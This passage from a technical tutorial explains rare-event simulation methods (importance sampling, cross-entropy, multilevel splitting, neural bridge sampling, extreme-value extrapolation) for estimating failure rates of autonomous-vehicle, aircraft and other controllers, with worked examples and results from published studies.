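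Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which is only the highest point of the ideal proposal q*. A search that returns many small variations of this failure has found only that one peak. To estimate P, the proposal has to match the width of that peak and include all the other peaks.

### A worked example

Suppose one number x, such as a sensor error measured in standard deviations, describes the whole scenario. It follows the standard Gaussian distribution N(0,1), and the controller fails when x is above 4. The true failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000, so random testing needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

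Now let the tester draw x from N(4,1), the same bell curve moved to the failure threshold. About half of the runs fail. The weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x),

so a failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. The average of c(x)w(x)² works out at e¹⁶ × Pr(X > 8) under the natural distribution, or 5.5P². The relative variance of a single run is therefore 4.5, and 450 runs bring the relative error down to 10%. That is 7,000 times fewer than random testing needs.

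Now suppose that the controller also fails when x is below −4. The true rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000, but a draw from N(4,1) falls below −4 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. The tester's 450 runs therefore look the same as before and still give an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate, with a reported error of 10%.

The estimator is still unbiased, since N(4,1) gives every value of x some probability. A draw at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion, and such draws would correct the average over an endless series of tests, but they are so unlikely that no real test would ever include one.

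| Proposal, with failures on both sides | Estimate the tester will see | Runs for a reported error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), random testing | 6.3 in 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| N(4,1) | 3.2 in 100,000 | 450 |
| Half N(4,1), half N(−4,1) | 6.3 in 100,000 | 450 |
| N(0,4²), four times as wide | 6.3 in 100,000 | 1,750 |

The two-part mixture needs as few runs as the one-sided proposal, but only a tester who already knows about the second region would choose it. The wide bell curve finds both regions without that knowledge, but it needs four times as many runs. With one disturbance, the extra runs are worth the lower risk of missing a region.

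A proposal can also be too narrow. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) studies the same one-sided example. The Gaussian that best fits the failures has a variance of only 0.047, because most failures lie just above the threshold of 4. When the proposal's variance is below one half, its density q(x) falls so fast that p(x)²/q(x) grows without limit as x increases, and the estimate has infinite variance. With the fitted Gaussian, a run at x = 5.5 would have a weight of about 2 and would push an estimate from 450 runs to roughly 150 times the true rate. A run that far out would turn up only about twice in a billion draws, so the estimate would usually look stable.

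Such a collapse is easier to notice in problems with more dimensions. Lorek and colleagues fitted mixtures of Gaussians to seven benchmark problems, 20 times each. Without a limit on how narrow the mixture could become, at least 19 of the 20 attempts on each of five problems gave an estimate that was zero or not finite. They then required every component to have more than half the natural variance in every direction, which guarantees that the estimate has finite variance if the natural distribution is Gaussian. None of the 140 attempts with that limit failed in this way. However, a finite variance can still be large, and the limit does not reveal whether the mixture has missed a failure region.

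### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for rare-event simulation, builds a proposal step by step without knowing where the failures are. Its name comes from the measure of fit. Out of a chosen family, it seeks the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal q*, which amounts to giving known failures the highest possible weighted log-probability. Each round has four steps:

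1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the natural distribution, and run the controller in them.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the most dangerous share ρ, called the elite fraction. The score of the mildest elite run becomes the level for this round. Once that level passes the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
3. Give each elite run its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), to correct for the current proposal.
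4. Fit the next proposal to the weighted elite runs. For a Gaussian with fixed width, the new mean is their weighted average.

When the level has reached the failure threshold, the tester fixes the proposal, draws a fresh batch and estimates P from it. In the one-sided example, with a fixed width and an elite fraction of 10%, large batches would give these values:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Where the top 10% begins | Level used | Mean of the next proposal |
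|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |

Over three rounds of 1,000 runs each, the share of runs that fail under the proposal rises from one in 30,000 to more than half. Its final mean of 4.23 matches the optimum that Lorek and colleagues calculate for this measure of fit.

A larger elite fraction slows the search. With half the runs in the elite, each level is the median of the last batch, and the same search takes about a dozen rounds. A smaller fraction speeds it up. An elite fraction of 1% needs only two rounds, but ten runs out of 1,000 then determine the next proposal. Ten runs may be enough to estimate one mean, but not hundreds. If eight of the ten fall on one side of a two-sided problem, the next batch will contain few runs from the other side, and the one after that perhaps none. The tester therefore has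 to enlarge the batch as the elite fraction shrinks.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, object that the cross-entropy method wastes information by discarding every run outside the elite, the runs that came closest to failure. An improved version instead weights each run on a smooth curve by how near it came to failure. The curve steepens each round until only failures count. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed component to the proposal, which keeps some runs far from the current centre, and gradually reduce its share.

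### Highway driving

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* remains one of the largest applications of the cross-entropy method to learned controllers. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The controller under test drove one vehicle, and neural networks trained to imitate recorded human drivers drove the other five. About 500 numbers defined each scenario: the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights in the last layer of the imitation network, which determined how the surrounding drivers behaved.

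The proposal was allowed to move each of those 404 weights only slightly, partly to keep the traffic realistic and partly to prevent extreme importance weights. Each round fitted its proposal to the elite 1% of a batch of 5,000 runs, or about 50 runs.

One controller relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor. The table gives the estimated rate at which its time to collision fell below each threshold, in cases per million runs, with standard errors.

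| Threshold | Random, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Random, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

With the same number of runs, importance sampling reduced the error for the rarest events and made no difference for the most common ones. But the 100,000 runs do not include the search for the proposal distribution, which took another 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). Using all 600,000 runs for random testing would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the 0.14-second threshold, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

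The search was worth the runs it used for the second controller, a neural network that drove from camera images. Its simulations ran about 15 times slower, so O'Kelly and colleagues reused the elite fraction and used only 20,000 runs for the search. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 further runs gave 59 ± 18 cases per million, against 113 ± 46 for random testing. The proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as the natural distribution.

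All four published estimates for the camera controller are lower than those from random testing. The gap is wide at 0.24 seconds, where the published estimate is 190 ± 31 and random testing gives 432 ± 90. The four estimates come from the same runs, so one unlucky batch could explain all the low values. A proposal that samples some kinds of dangerous traffic too rarely would also produce low estimates. The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster, and its starting conditions varied only half as much as natural ones.

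### A stress-testing policy as the proposal

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the adversary from adaptive stress testing as a proposal distribution. At each time step, the simulator draws a disturbance from the natural distribution and, 95% of the time, adds the adversary's choice to it. The runs therefore scatter around the adversary's path to failure instead of repeating it.

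Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind and fails if it lands more than one unit from the centreline. The aircraft doesn't steer, so its final position is its starting offset plus ten random gusts, and a formula gives the failure rate as 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. Random testing would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure. After training the adversary on 25,000 runs, they drew 10 million more and obtained an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ (standard error 1.38 × 10⁻¹³), which is 19% too low.

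Random testing would need about 14 trillion runs to reach the same relative error of 42%. But a proposal derived by hand from the formula would reach 10% in fewer than 1,000 runs, so the result is still far from the best possible.

The example's parameters suggest that most of the remaining error arose because the adversary controlled the gusts but not the starting offset, which still came from the natural distribution. A typical failure starts a little over half a unit off the centreline, more than five standard deviations out, and 10 million natural draws contain only one or two starts that far away. The method was therefore sampling only part of the failure region, like the tester who uses N(4,1) on a two-sided problem.

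Lipkis and Agogino warn that a partly trained adversary consistently underestimates the failure rate and that long runs make the estimate less reliable. In later slides, they describe replacing the importance weights with Markov chain sampling, which moves from one failing run to another by small random changes. In the same slides, they report that an adversary trained against a collision-avoidance system for small drones caused a failure in 97% of its runs, but they give no failure rate for that system.

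### Proposals that depend on the current state

An inverted pendulum disturbed by random torques can fall left or right, so a proposal that always adds a push to the left finds only half of the failures. A proposal that depends on the state can cover both directions by pushing the pendulum whichever way it leans.

Corso proposed sampling distributions of this kind in 2021, though the size of the state space limited them. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use neural networks that take the state s and give the mean and spread of a Gaussian for the next disturbance. If d(x|s) is the natural distribution of that disturbance, everything else in the run has the same probability under both distributions and cancels. The weight of a run is then the product over its time steps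 of

d(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t).

Training uses a set of runs that gradually moves closer to failure. For each run in the set, the current proposal distribution generates a new run, which replaces the old one with probability min(1, w′/w). Here w is the old run's importance weight multiplied by a smooth measure of how close that run came to failure, and w′ is the same quantity for the new run. The networks then learn to make the runs in the updated set more probable.

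The comparison below gives the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy version uses the same proposal at every step, whatever the state.

| System | True failure rate | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car at a crossing | 5.9 in 100,000 | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
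| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The "true" rates are estimates from 10 million random runs each, so they are uncertain by 4% to 7%. The remaining errors of the state-dependent proposal are no larger than that.

In the pendulum problem, the cross-entropy proposal missed a failure region. It pushed in only one direction, so it found only one of the two ways to fall and gave about half the true failure rate. The estimates from the ten trials were within a few percentage points of each other. A trial that found the other fall would have given the same estimate, because the two falls are equally likely. Comparing rates across repeated searches would therefore not have exposed the error, but comparing the failures themselves might have.

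### Diffusion models and other learned samplers

A single Gaussian fits a scattered set of failures poorly, even if it changes with the state. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a diffusion model trained to generate whole sequences of disturbances. The model takes a desired safety margin as an input, so the tester can request sequences that end in failure before the model has been trained on many.

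Training resembles the cross-entropy method. The model generates 10,000 sequences, each for a requested margin between the current level and failure, and the simulator measures the actual margins. The level moves to the cutoff for the worst 30% or 50% of these margins, and the model trains on every earlier run whose margin fell below the previous level. Keeping the old runs helps keep the model from forgetting a failure region that the latest batch missed.

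In a simulated lunar landing, the lander missed its pad 5.6 times in 10 million under random testing. The study compared each method's failures with 1,000 genuine ones and measured coverage as the share of genuine failures with a generated one close by. After 100,000 training runs, 67% of the diffusion model's runs failed, and its coverage was 88%. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91% of its runs but covered only 3% of the genuine ones, because it kept producing nearly the same crash. A cross-entropy proposal made of two Gaussians found no failures.

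*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to varying starting positions at a four-way junction. The tested car receives erroneous sensor readings of a second vehicle, which arrives from one of four directions.

| Second vehicle comes from | Natural failure rate | Diffusion: share failing | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: share failing | Cross-entropy: coverage |
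|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 80% | 0% | – |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 43% | 0.69% | 24% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 78% | 1.4% | 38% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 90% | 1.3% | 48% |

The diffusion model raised the failure rate about 150,000-fold for vehicles from the south, but only sixfold for vehicles from the north. Cross-entropy found more failures from the north, but repeatedly found the same few kinds. The diffusion model also missed over half of the genuine failures from the west.

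Neither study estimates a failure rate from its samples. Calculating an importance weight requires the exact value of q(x), and it is far easier to generate samples from a diffusion model than to calculate their probabilities. The coverage figures also depend on a collection of genuine failures, which took 707 million random runs for vehicles from the south. Nobody could check coverage this way on a system too safe for random testing. Both studies tested controllers that followed fixed rules, not learned ones.

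Normalizing flows avoid the first difficulty. A flow is a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into scenarios through reversible steps, so q(x) can be calculated exactly. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches the flow's input noise for values that lead to failures. An ordinary proposal stretched over two failure regions uses many runs on the safe scenarios between them, while this approach places more runs in the failure regions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows and trains them to stay apart so that they don't all cover the same failures. The number of failure regions doesn't have to be known in advance. Other proposals use a failure predictor, a model that estimates which scenarios will fail.

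### Weight degeneracy

Importance sampling tends to become unreliable as the number of disturbances grows, because a few runs acquire nearly all of the total weight. This is called weight degeneracy.

The wide proposal N(0,4²) needed only 1,750 runs in the example with one disturbance. Suppose the scenario has ten more disturbances that do not affect the controller, and the tester, unaware of this, widens them all in the same way. Each adds random variation to the weights and multiplies the average squared weight by 2.9. The estimate then needs about 71 million runs, 45 times as many as random testing. A wide proposal is therefore a practical safeguard against missed failures only when the scenario has few dimensions.

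Long runs have the same problem, because a run's weight is the product of one factor per time step. If the proposal shifts each of 50 Gaussian disturbances by 0.57 standard deviations, a run whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean has about 3,000 times the weight of a run one standard deviation below it.

More steps do not by themselves increase the number of runs required, however. If the controller fails when the sum of the disturbances exceeds four of its natural standard deviations, that same shift requires only 450 runs, as in the one-dimensional example, because the weight depends only on the sum and most failing runs have sums just above the threshold. The required number of runs grows when the shift is also applied to steps that don't affect whether the controller fails. Each such shift of 0.57 multiplies the number by about 1.4, and 40 of them multiply it by over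 300,000.

Testers can therefore reduce degeneracy by changing less of the original distribution. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) fits each Gaussian in the mixture along only a few important directions, because a system usually has far fewer kinds of failure than disturbances. The state-dependent proposals above learn to intervene only where it helps. For the F-16, they distorted the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up. Testers can also change only the starting conditions, which leaves a single ratio instead of a product of ratios. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) can use either kind of weight for a walking robot whose learned controller fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs.

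### What the diagnostics can detect

The usual check for degeneracy is the effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 100 failing runs have equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 100. If one run weighs 1,000 and the other 99 weigh 1 each, the ESS is about 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one run. In the one-sided example, the 450 runs contain about 225 failures with an ESS of 82, which is enough for the 10% error.

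If there are also failures below −4, the same proposal still gives an effective sample size of 82, because the formula includes only runs that took place. The standard error has the same defect. A tester could check whether the weights of all runs, including safe ones, average 1, as they should in theory. In 450 draws from N(4,1), they will typically average less than 0.2, because the proposal hardly ever samples the middle of the natural distribution. This low average correctly indicates poor coverage, but it doesn't help the tester detect failures below −4, because it appears whether or not they exist.

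*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that cross-entropy can underestimate the failure rate with no visible sign of error, even in problems where a stronger disturbance never turns a failure into a safe run. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating bounds on the rate instead of the rate itself. A neural network first learns the approximate shape of the failure region. The proposal distribution then combines Gaussians centered at the most likely points on the region's edge. The guarantee on the bounds depends on assumptions about the region's shape, which a tester can't confirm from runs alone.

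Lipkis and Agogino recommend a separate random test, which can put an upper bound on the failure rate even if it finds no failures. In the two-sided example, about 95,000 random runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure below −4. That is far fewer than the 1.6 million needed to measure the rate by random testing alone, but over 200 times as many as the 450 runs that gave the wrong answer.

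## Approaching a rare failure through easier thresholds

A controller may hit the pedestrian at the crossing only once in a million runs, yet pass within three metres of her in one run out of ten, and within two metres in one out of ten of those. Multilevel splitting uses such intermediate thresholds, or levels, to reach a rare failure in steps that are each easy to simulate. Let F₁ be the set of scenarios that pass the first level, F₂ the set that also pass the second, and F_m the set of failures. Each set contains the next, so

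P = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(F_m | F_{m−1}).

A probability of one in a million can be written as the product of six factors of 0.1, and a tester can estimate each factor from a few hundred runs. The cross-entropy method also raises the threshold round by round, but it fits a proposal distribution to its elite runs. Splitting copies the elite runs instead, so it needs no importance weights and avoids weight degeneracy.

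*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) traces splitting to the 1950s. Versions that set the levels automatically appeared in the 2000s under several names, including adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation.

### Subset simulation step by step

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how often earthquakes would damage buildings and bridges. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives an introduction to the algorithm. With 1,000 runs per level and a fraction of 0.1, it works like this:

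1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the natural distribution p(x) and run the controller in each.
2. Rank the runs by score. Set the first level halfway between the scores of the 100th and 101st most dangerous runs, and discard the 900 safer ones.
3. Use each of the 100 survivors to start a Markov chain, a sequence in which every scenario is a random change to the one before. Nine new scenarios per survivor bring the batch back to 1,000.
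4. Rank the new batch, set the next level in the same way and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 runs in a batch are failures. After L levels, the estimate of P is 0.1^L times the share of failures in the last batch.

Each change in step 3 must pass two tests. For every setting in the scenario, such as the walking speed, the algorithm proposes a nearby value y to replace the current value x. It accepts y with probability min(1, p(y)/p(x)) and otherwise keeps x. It then runs the controller in the resulting scenario and adds that scenario to the batch if the score is still beyond the level. Otherwise, it adds the previous scenario to the batch again.

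Suppose the level is 1.28 for a sensor error measured in standard deviations, and a survivor has an error of 1.6. A proposed error of 2.0 is less likely under p(x), so it passes the first test with probability 0.49. A proposed error of 1.2 always passes the first test but fails the second because it is below the level. The survivors follow the natural distribution restricted to scenarios beyond the level, and the two tests preserve that distribution, so the new scenarios follow it too. The settings can be tested one at a time only if they are independent under p(x). If they are dependent, the tester has to generate them from independent random numbers and change those numbers instead.

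### One in a million

Suppose the controller fails when that sensor error exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million runs. With large batches, the levels would settle near these values:

| Batch | New runs | Level | Probability of passing the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
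| 6 | 900 | 4.75 (failure) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The search takes 5,500 runs. If all runs in a batch were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Random testing would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error.

Importance sampling from a bell curve centred on 4.75 would reach the same error in about 100 runs. But the tester would have to know which way to move the curve, while subset simulation needs only the score.

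### Why the true error is larger

The 1,000 runs in a batch are not independent, because they form 100 families of ten whose members resemble one another. The batch therefore contains less information than 1,000 separate draws. Very small changes to a scenario produce near-copies, and very large ones mostly fail the tests and leave exact duplicates. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, recommend adjusting the size of the changes until between 30% and 50% of the changed scenarios stay beyond the level.

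They also measured how much the resemblance between runs increases the error. In a test problem with 1,000 disturbances and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a calculation that treated the runs as independent gave a relative error of 16%. The error across 50 repeated searches was 28%, so the variance was three times as large as calculated. For a simulated six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, the calculated error was 13% and the measured error was 20%. If the variance also tripled in the one-in-a-million example, the error would be about 40%, and random testing would need 6 million runs to match it instead of 19 million. Six million is still 1,100 times as many runs as subset simulation uses.

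Many families also die out. Even if relatives passed each new level independently, only about 30 of the first 100 survivors would still have descendants among the final failures. A list of 100 failures from one search may therefore come from 30 or fewer of the original random draws.

A single search can produce an estimate that is far off, even on an easy problem. Zuev used 9,100 runs to estimate a probability of one in 10 billion and got 1.58 in 10 billion, which is 58% too high. Independent runs would have had an error of 30%.

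### Choosing the levels

A tester can fix the levels in advance, for example at gaps of three, two and one metres. *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) warns that if two levels are too far apart, almost no run gets from one to the next, which is the original problem again. Good spacing depends on how quickly the probability falls from level to level, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Most searches therefore set the levels adaptively, as in the steps above, and the tester chooses only the fraction p₀ of runs that survives each level.

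A small p₀ needs few levels but many runs at each. For a fixed total number of runs, Zuev and colleagues show that the variance is proportional to

(1 − p₀) / (p₀ (ln p₀)²),

which is lowest at a p₀ of about 0.2. The usual choice of 0.1 makes the relative error only 5% larger than this minimum, and 0.3 makes it 2% larger. At 0.5 the error is 16% larger, and at 0.01 it is 74% larger. The formula assumes that the resemblance within families does not depend on p₀, which is doubtful at the extremes, since a fraction of 0.01 means chains of 100 scenarios. Direct experiments also favour values in this range. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) compared several fractions and batch sizes for a variant of the method and found the smallest error at 0.1, with 2,000 initial runs.

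Adaptive levels could bias the estimate, because the same runs set each level and estimate the probability of passing it. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate is correct on average if every replacement is an exact, independent draw from beyond the level. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, extended the result to simulations that advance in discrete time steps, whatever the score and the number of copies. Their guarantee does not cover every adaptive scheme. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations for continuous-time processes generally lack it. A cautious tester can choose the levels with one search and estimate the probabilities with a second,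 independent search.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be too low most of the time. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated one search 500 times and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, with a long tail of high values. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normally distributed, so error bars make more sense on a logarithmic scale.

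### A commercial driver-assistance system

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system, which uses neural networks to interpret camera images. Each run put OpenPilot among five other vehicles for up to ten seconds, with varying weather, speeds and driving behaviour. A run's score was its smallest time to collision, and a score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. Failures occurred in about 1 in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,250 miles.

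Splitting did better than random testing only for events rarer than 1 in 1,000. At the failure threshold, it had about a tenth of the variance of random testing with the same number of runs. In theory, independent copies and a fraction of 0.1 would have reduced the variance about 70-fold. The researchers then trained a normalizing flow on the failures and used it as a proposal distribution. This lowered the variance about 100-fold for times to collision below one second, even counting the runs spent on splitting.

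The failures were also useful for repairing the system. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not account for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Tests of either component alone would have missed the fault.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards a run that falls a centimetre short of the level and keeps one that passes it by a centimetre. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace this hard barrier with a smooth penalty. Let f(x) be the safety score and γ the failure threshold, so that the controller fails when f(x) ≤ γ. Round k samples scenarios in proportion to

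ρ_k(x) = p(x) × exp(−β_k × max(0, f(x) − γ)).

At β = 0 this is the natural distribution. As β grows, the weight of safe scenarios approaches zero, leaving only failures. A run that misses failure by one metre keeps 14% of its natural weight at β = 2 and 0.005% at β = 10. The algorithm chooses each new β so that the total weight shrinks by no more than a set factor.

If Z_k is the total weight in round k, the failure rate equals the product of all the ratios Z_k/Z_{k−1}, multiplied by the share of failures in the last batch. Each ratio is estimated from two neighbouring batches:

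Z_k/Z_{k−1} ≈ (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over batch k−1) / (average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over batch k).

This works well when the two distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, the method trains a normalizing flow after every round to transform the current batch into a spherical Gaussian. This also helps the Markov chains, which take small random steps and can explore a spherical region more easily than a thin, curved region of dangerous scenarios. The chains also use the gradient of the score, which shows how to change a scenario to make it more dangerous. Few detailed simulators provide gradients, so the tester may have to estimate them with a statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

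On each task, every method in the comparison had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs. The table gives relative errors over ten trials, converted from the published mean squared errors.

| Task | Failure rate | Random testing | Splitting | Smooth penalty, no flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-dimensional problem | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
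| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing controller A | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing controller B | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The hill-climbing car and the two racing cars had learned controllers, and splitting did badly on all three. Engineers had formally proved that the hill-climbing controller would succeed from any starting position within a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 16 runs per million. These failures lay in a thin, irregular region where the chains in ordinary splitting barely moved, so splitting was less accurate than random testing.

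The two racing controllers steered from images and had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but A failed more than twice as often as B. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish them at very low rewards, where random testing could not. Its errors of 48% and 35% are still large, and they exclude any systematic error because the reference rates came from only 2 million random runs each.

### When the score leads the wrong way

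Every one of these methods assumes that scenarios close to failure by the score are also a route to the failures that matter. Breitung built counterexamples. In one, a system has two Gaussian disturbances and fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, so u₁ causes 99% of the failures. But the score is the smaller of two quantities that fall at different rates. The first falls slowly until u₁ reaches 3.5 and then steeply, while the second falls steeply until u₂ reaches 2 and then slowly. The probabilities of reaching each score follow from the formulas:

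| Score below | Because of u₁ | Because of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.011% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.007% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| 0 (failure) | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

With 500 runs per level, the second level is at a score of about 0.27 and keeps 50 runs. On average, only 0.5 of those runs got there through u₁. A typical search therefore loses the u₁ branch, follows only u₂ and reports a failure rate about 110 times too low. Its output looks normal because a tenth of the runs pass each level. A score equal to the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂ describes the same failures and would have led the search to the u₁ branch.

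The same thing could happen at the crossing. The gap shrinks gradually as the pedestrian steps out later, so the search moves toward scenarios where she steps out late. Low sun may not change the gap until the camera suddenly stops detecting anyone, and by then the search has discarded the scenarios with low sun.

A search can also lose failure regions by chance. In another of Breitung's examples, four equally likely failure regions lie in four directions. Only 9 of 50 searches found all four, while 29 found three, 11 found two and one found only one. Breitung expects these losses to lower the estimated failure rate. They need not do so in this symmetric case, because samples heading toward any of the four regions are equally likely to pass the next level, so the remaining samples also represent the lost ones, though the list of failures is still incomplete. The estimate becomes too low when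 samples heading toward the lost region would have passed later levels more often than the others.

More runs per level make such losses less likely, but the tester cannot tell from the search itself how many are enough. Repeating the search with a different score is a better way to check whether the original score was misleading. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the levels of subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to cover several separate failure regions.

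### Random simulators and pass/fail results

The original form of splitting copies a simulation when it crosses a level and lets each copy continue with new random numbers. In a deterministic simulator, all the copies would do the same thing. Subset simulation avoids this by changing the scenario and restarting the simulation. It works best when the simulator adds no randomness of its own, because otherwise a run may pass a level by luck, and copies of its scenario may be less dangerous than its score indicates. Norden and colleagues had to make OpenPilot repeatable first, because its components normally exchange messages in an unpredictable order.

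With only pass/fail results, splitting has no intermediate levels to set and becomes random testing. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the tester can run each scenario many times to estimate its failure probability, f(x), and use that as the score. But measuring f(x) takes thousands of runs even for a scenario that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory takes a further shortcut. The tester simulates only as far as the near misses and calculates the rest. Suppose Y measures danger and u is a high threshold. Under broad conditions, the amount by which Y exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

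Pr(Y > u + z | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−z/σ). Road-safety researchers use this approach to estimate crash rates from recorded near misses.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 random runs at the crossing end with a gap of less than one metre, and those gaps fall short of a metre by 15 centimetres on average. With ξ = 0, the chance that one of these 100 runs ends in a collision is exp(−1/0.15), or 0.0013, so the failure rate is 1.3 in 100,000. But 100 near misses determine ξ only to within about 0.1. With the same data, the rate rises to 3.9 in 100,000 at ξ = 0.1 and falls to 0.09 at ξ = −0.1. At ξ = −0.2, the fitted tail ends at a gap of ten centimetres, which would make a collision impossible.

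Choosing the threshold means balancing bias against the amount of data. A threshold of three metres would supply far more data, but most of it would describe ordinary braking, which biases the fit. A threshold of half a metre would leave only three or four runs to fit. Extrapolation from near misses also cannot predict a failure with a different cause, such as a camera that doesn't detect the pedestrian at all.

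Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme-value theory to language models. They wanted to predict from a small test whether a model would ever give, say, instructions for making a dangerous chemical once it had received many more requests. A single answer either contains the instructions or does not, so they used the probability p that a given request produces them, the equivalent of f(x). They converted each p to a score,

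ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were. Extending the line predicts the most dangerous request in a much larger set. For example, if the top 1% of requests begin at p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.0001, then −ln p shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The line predicts a p of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

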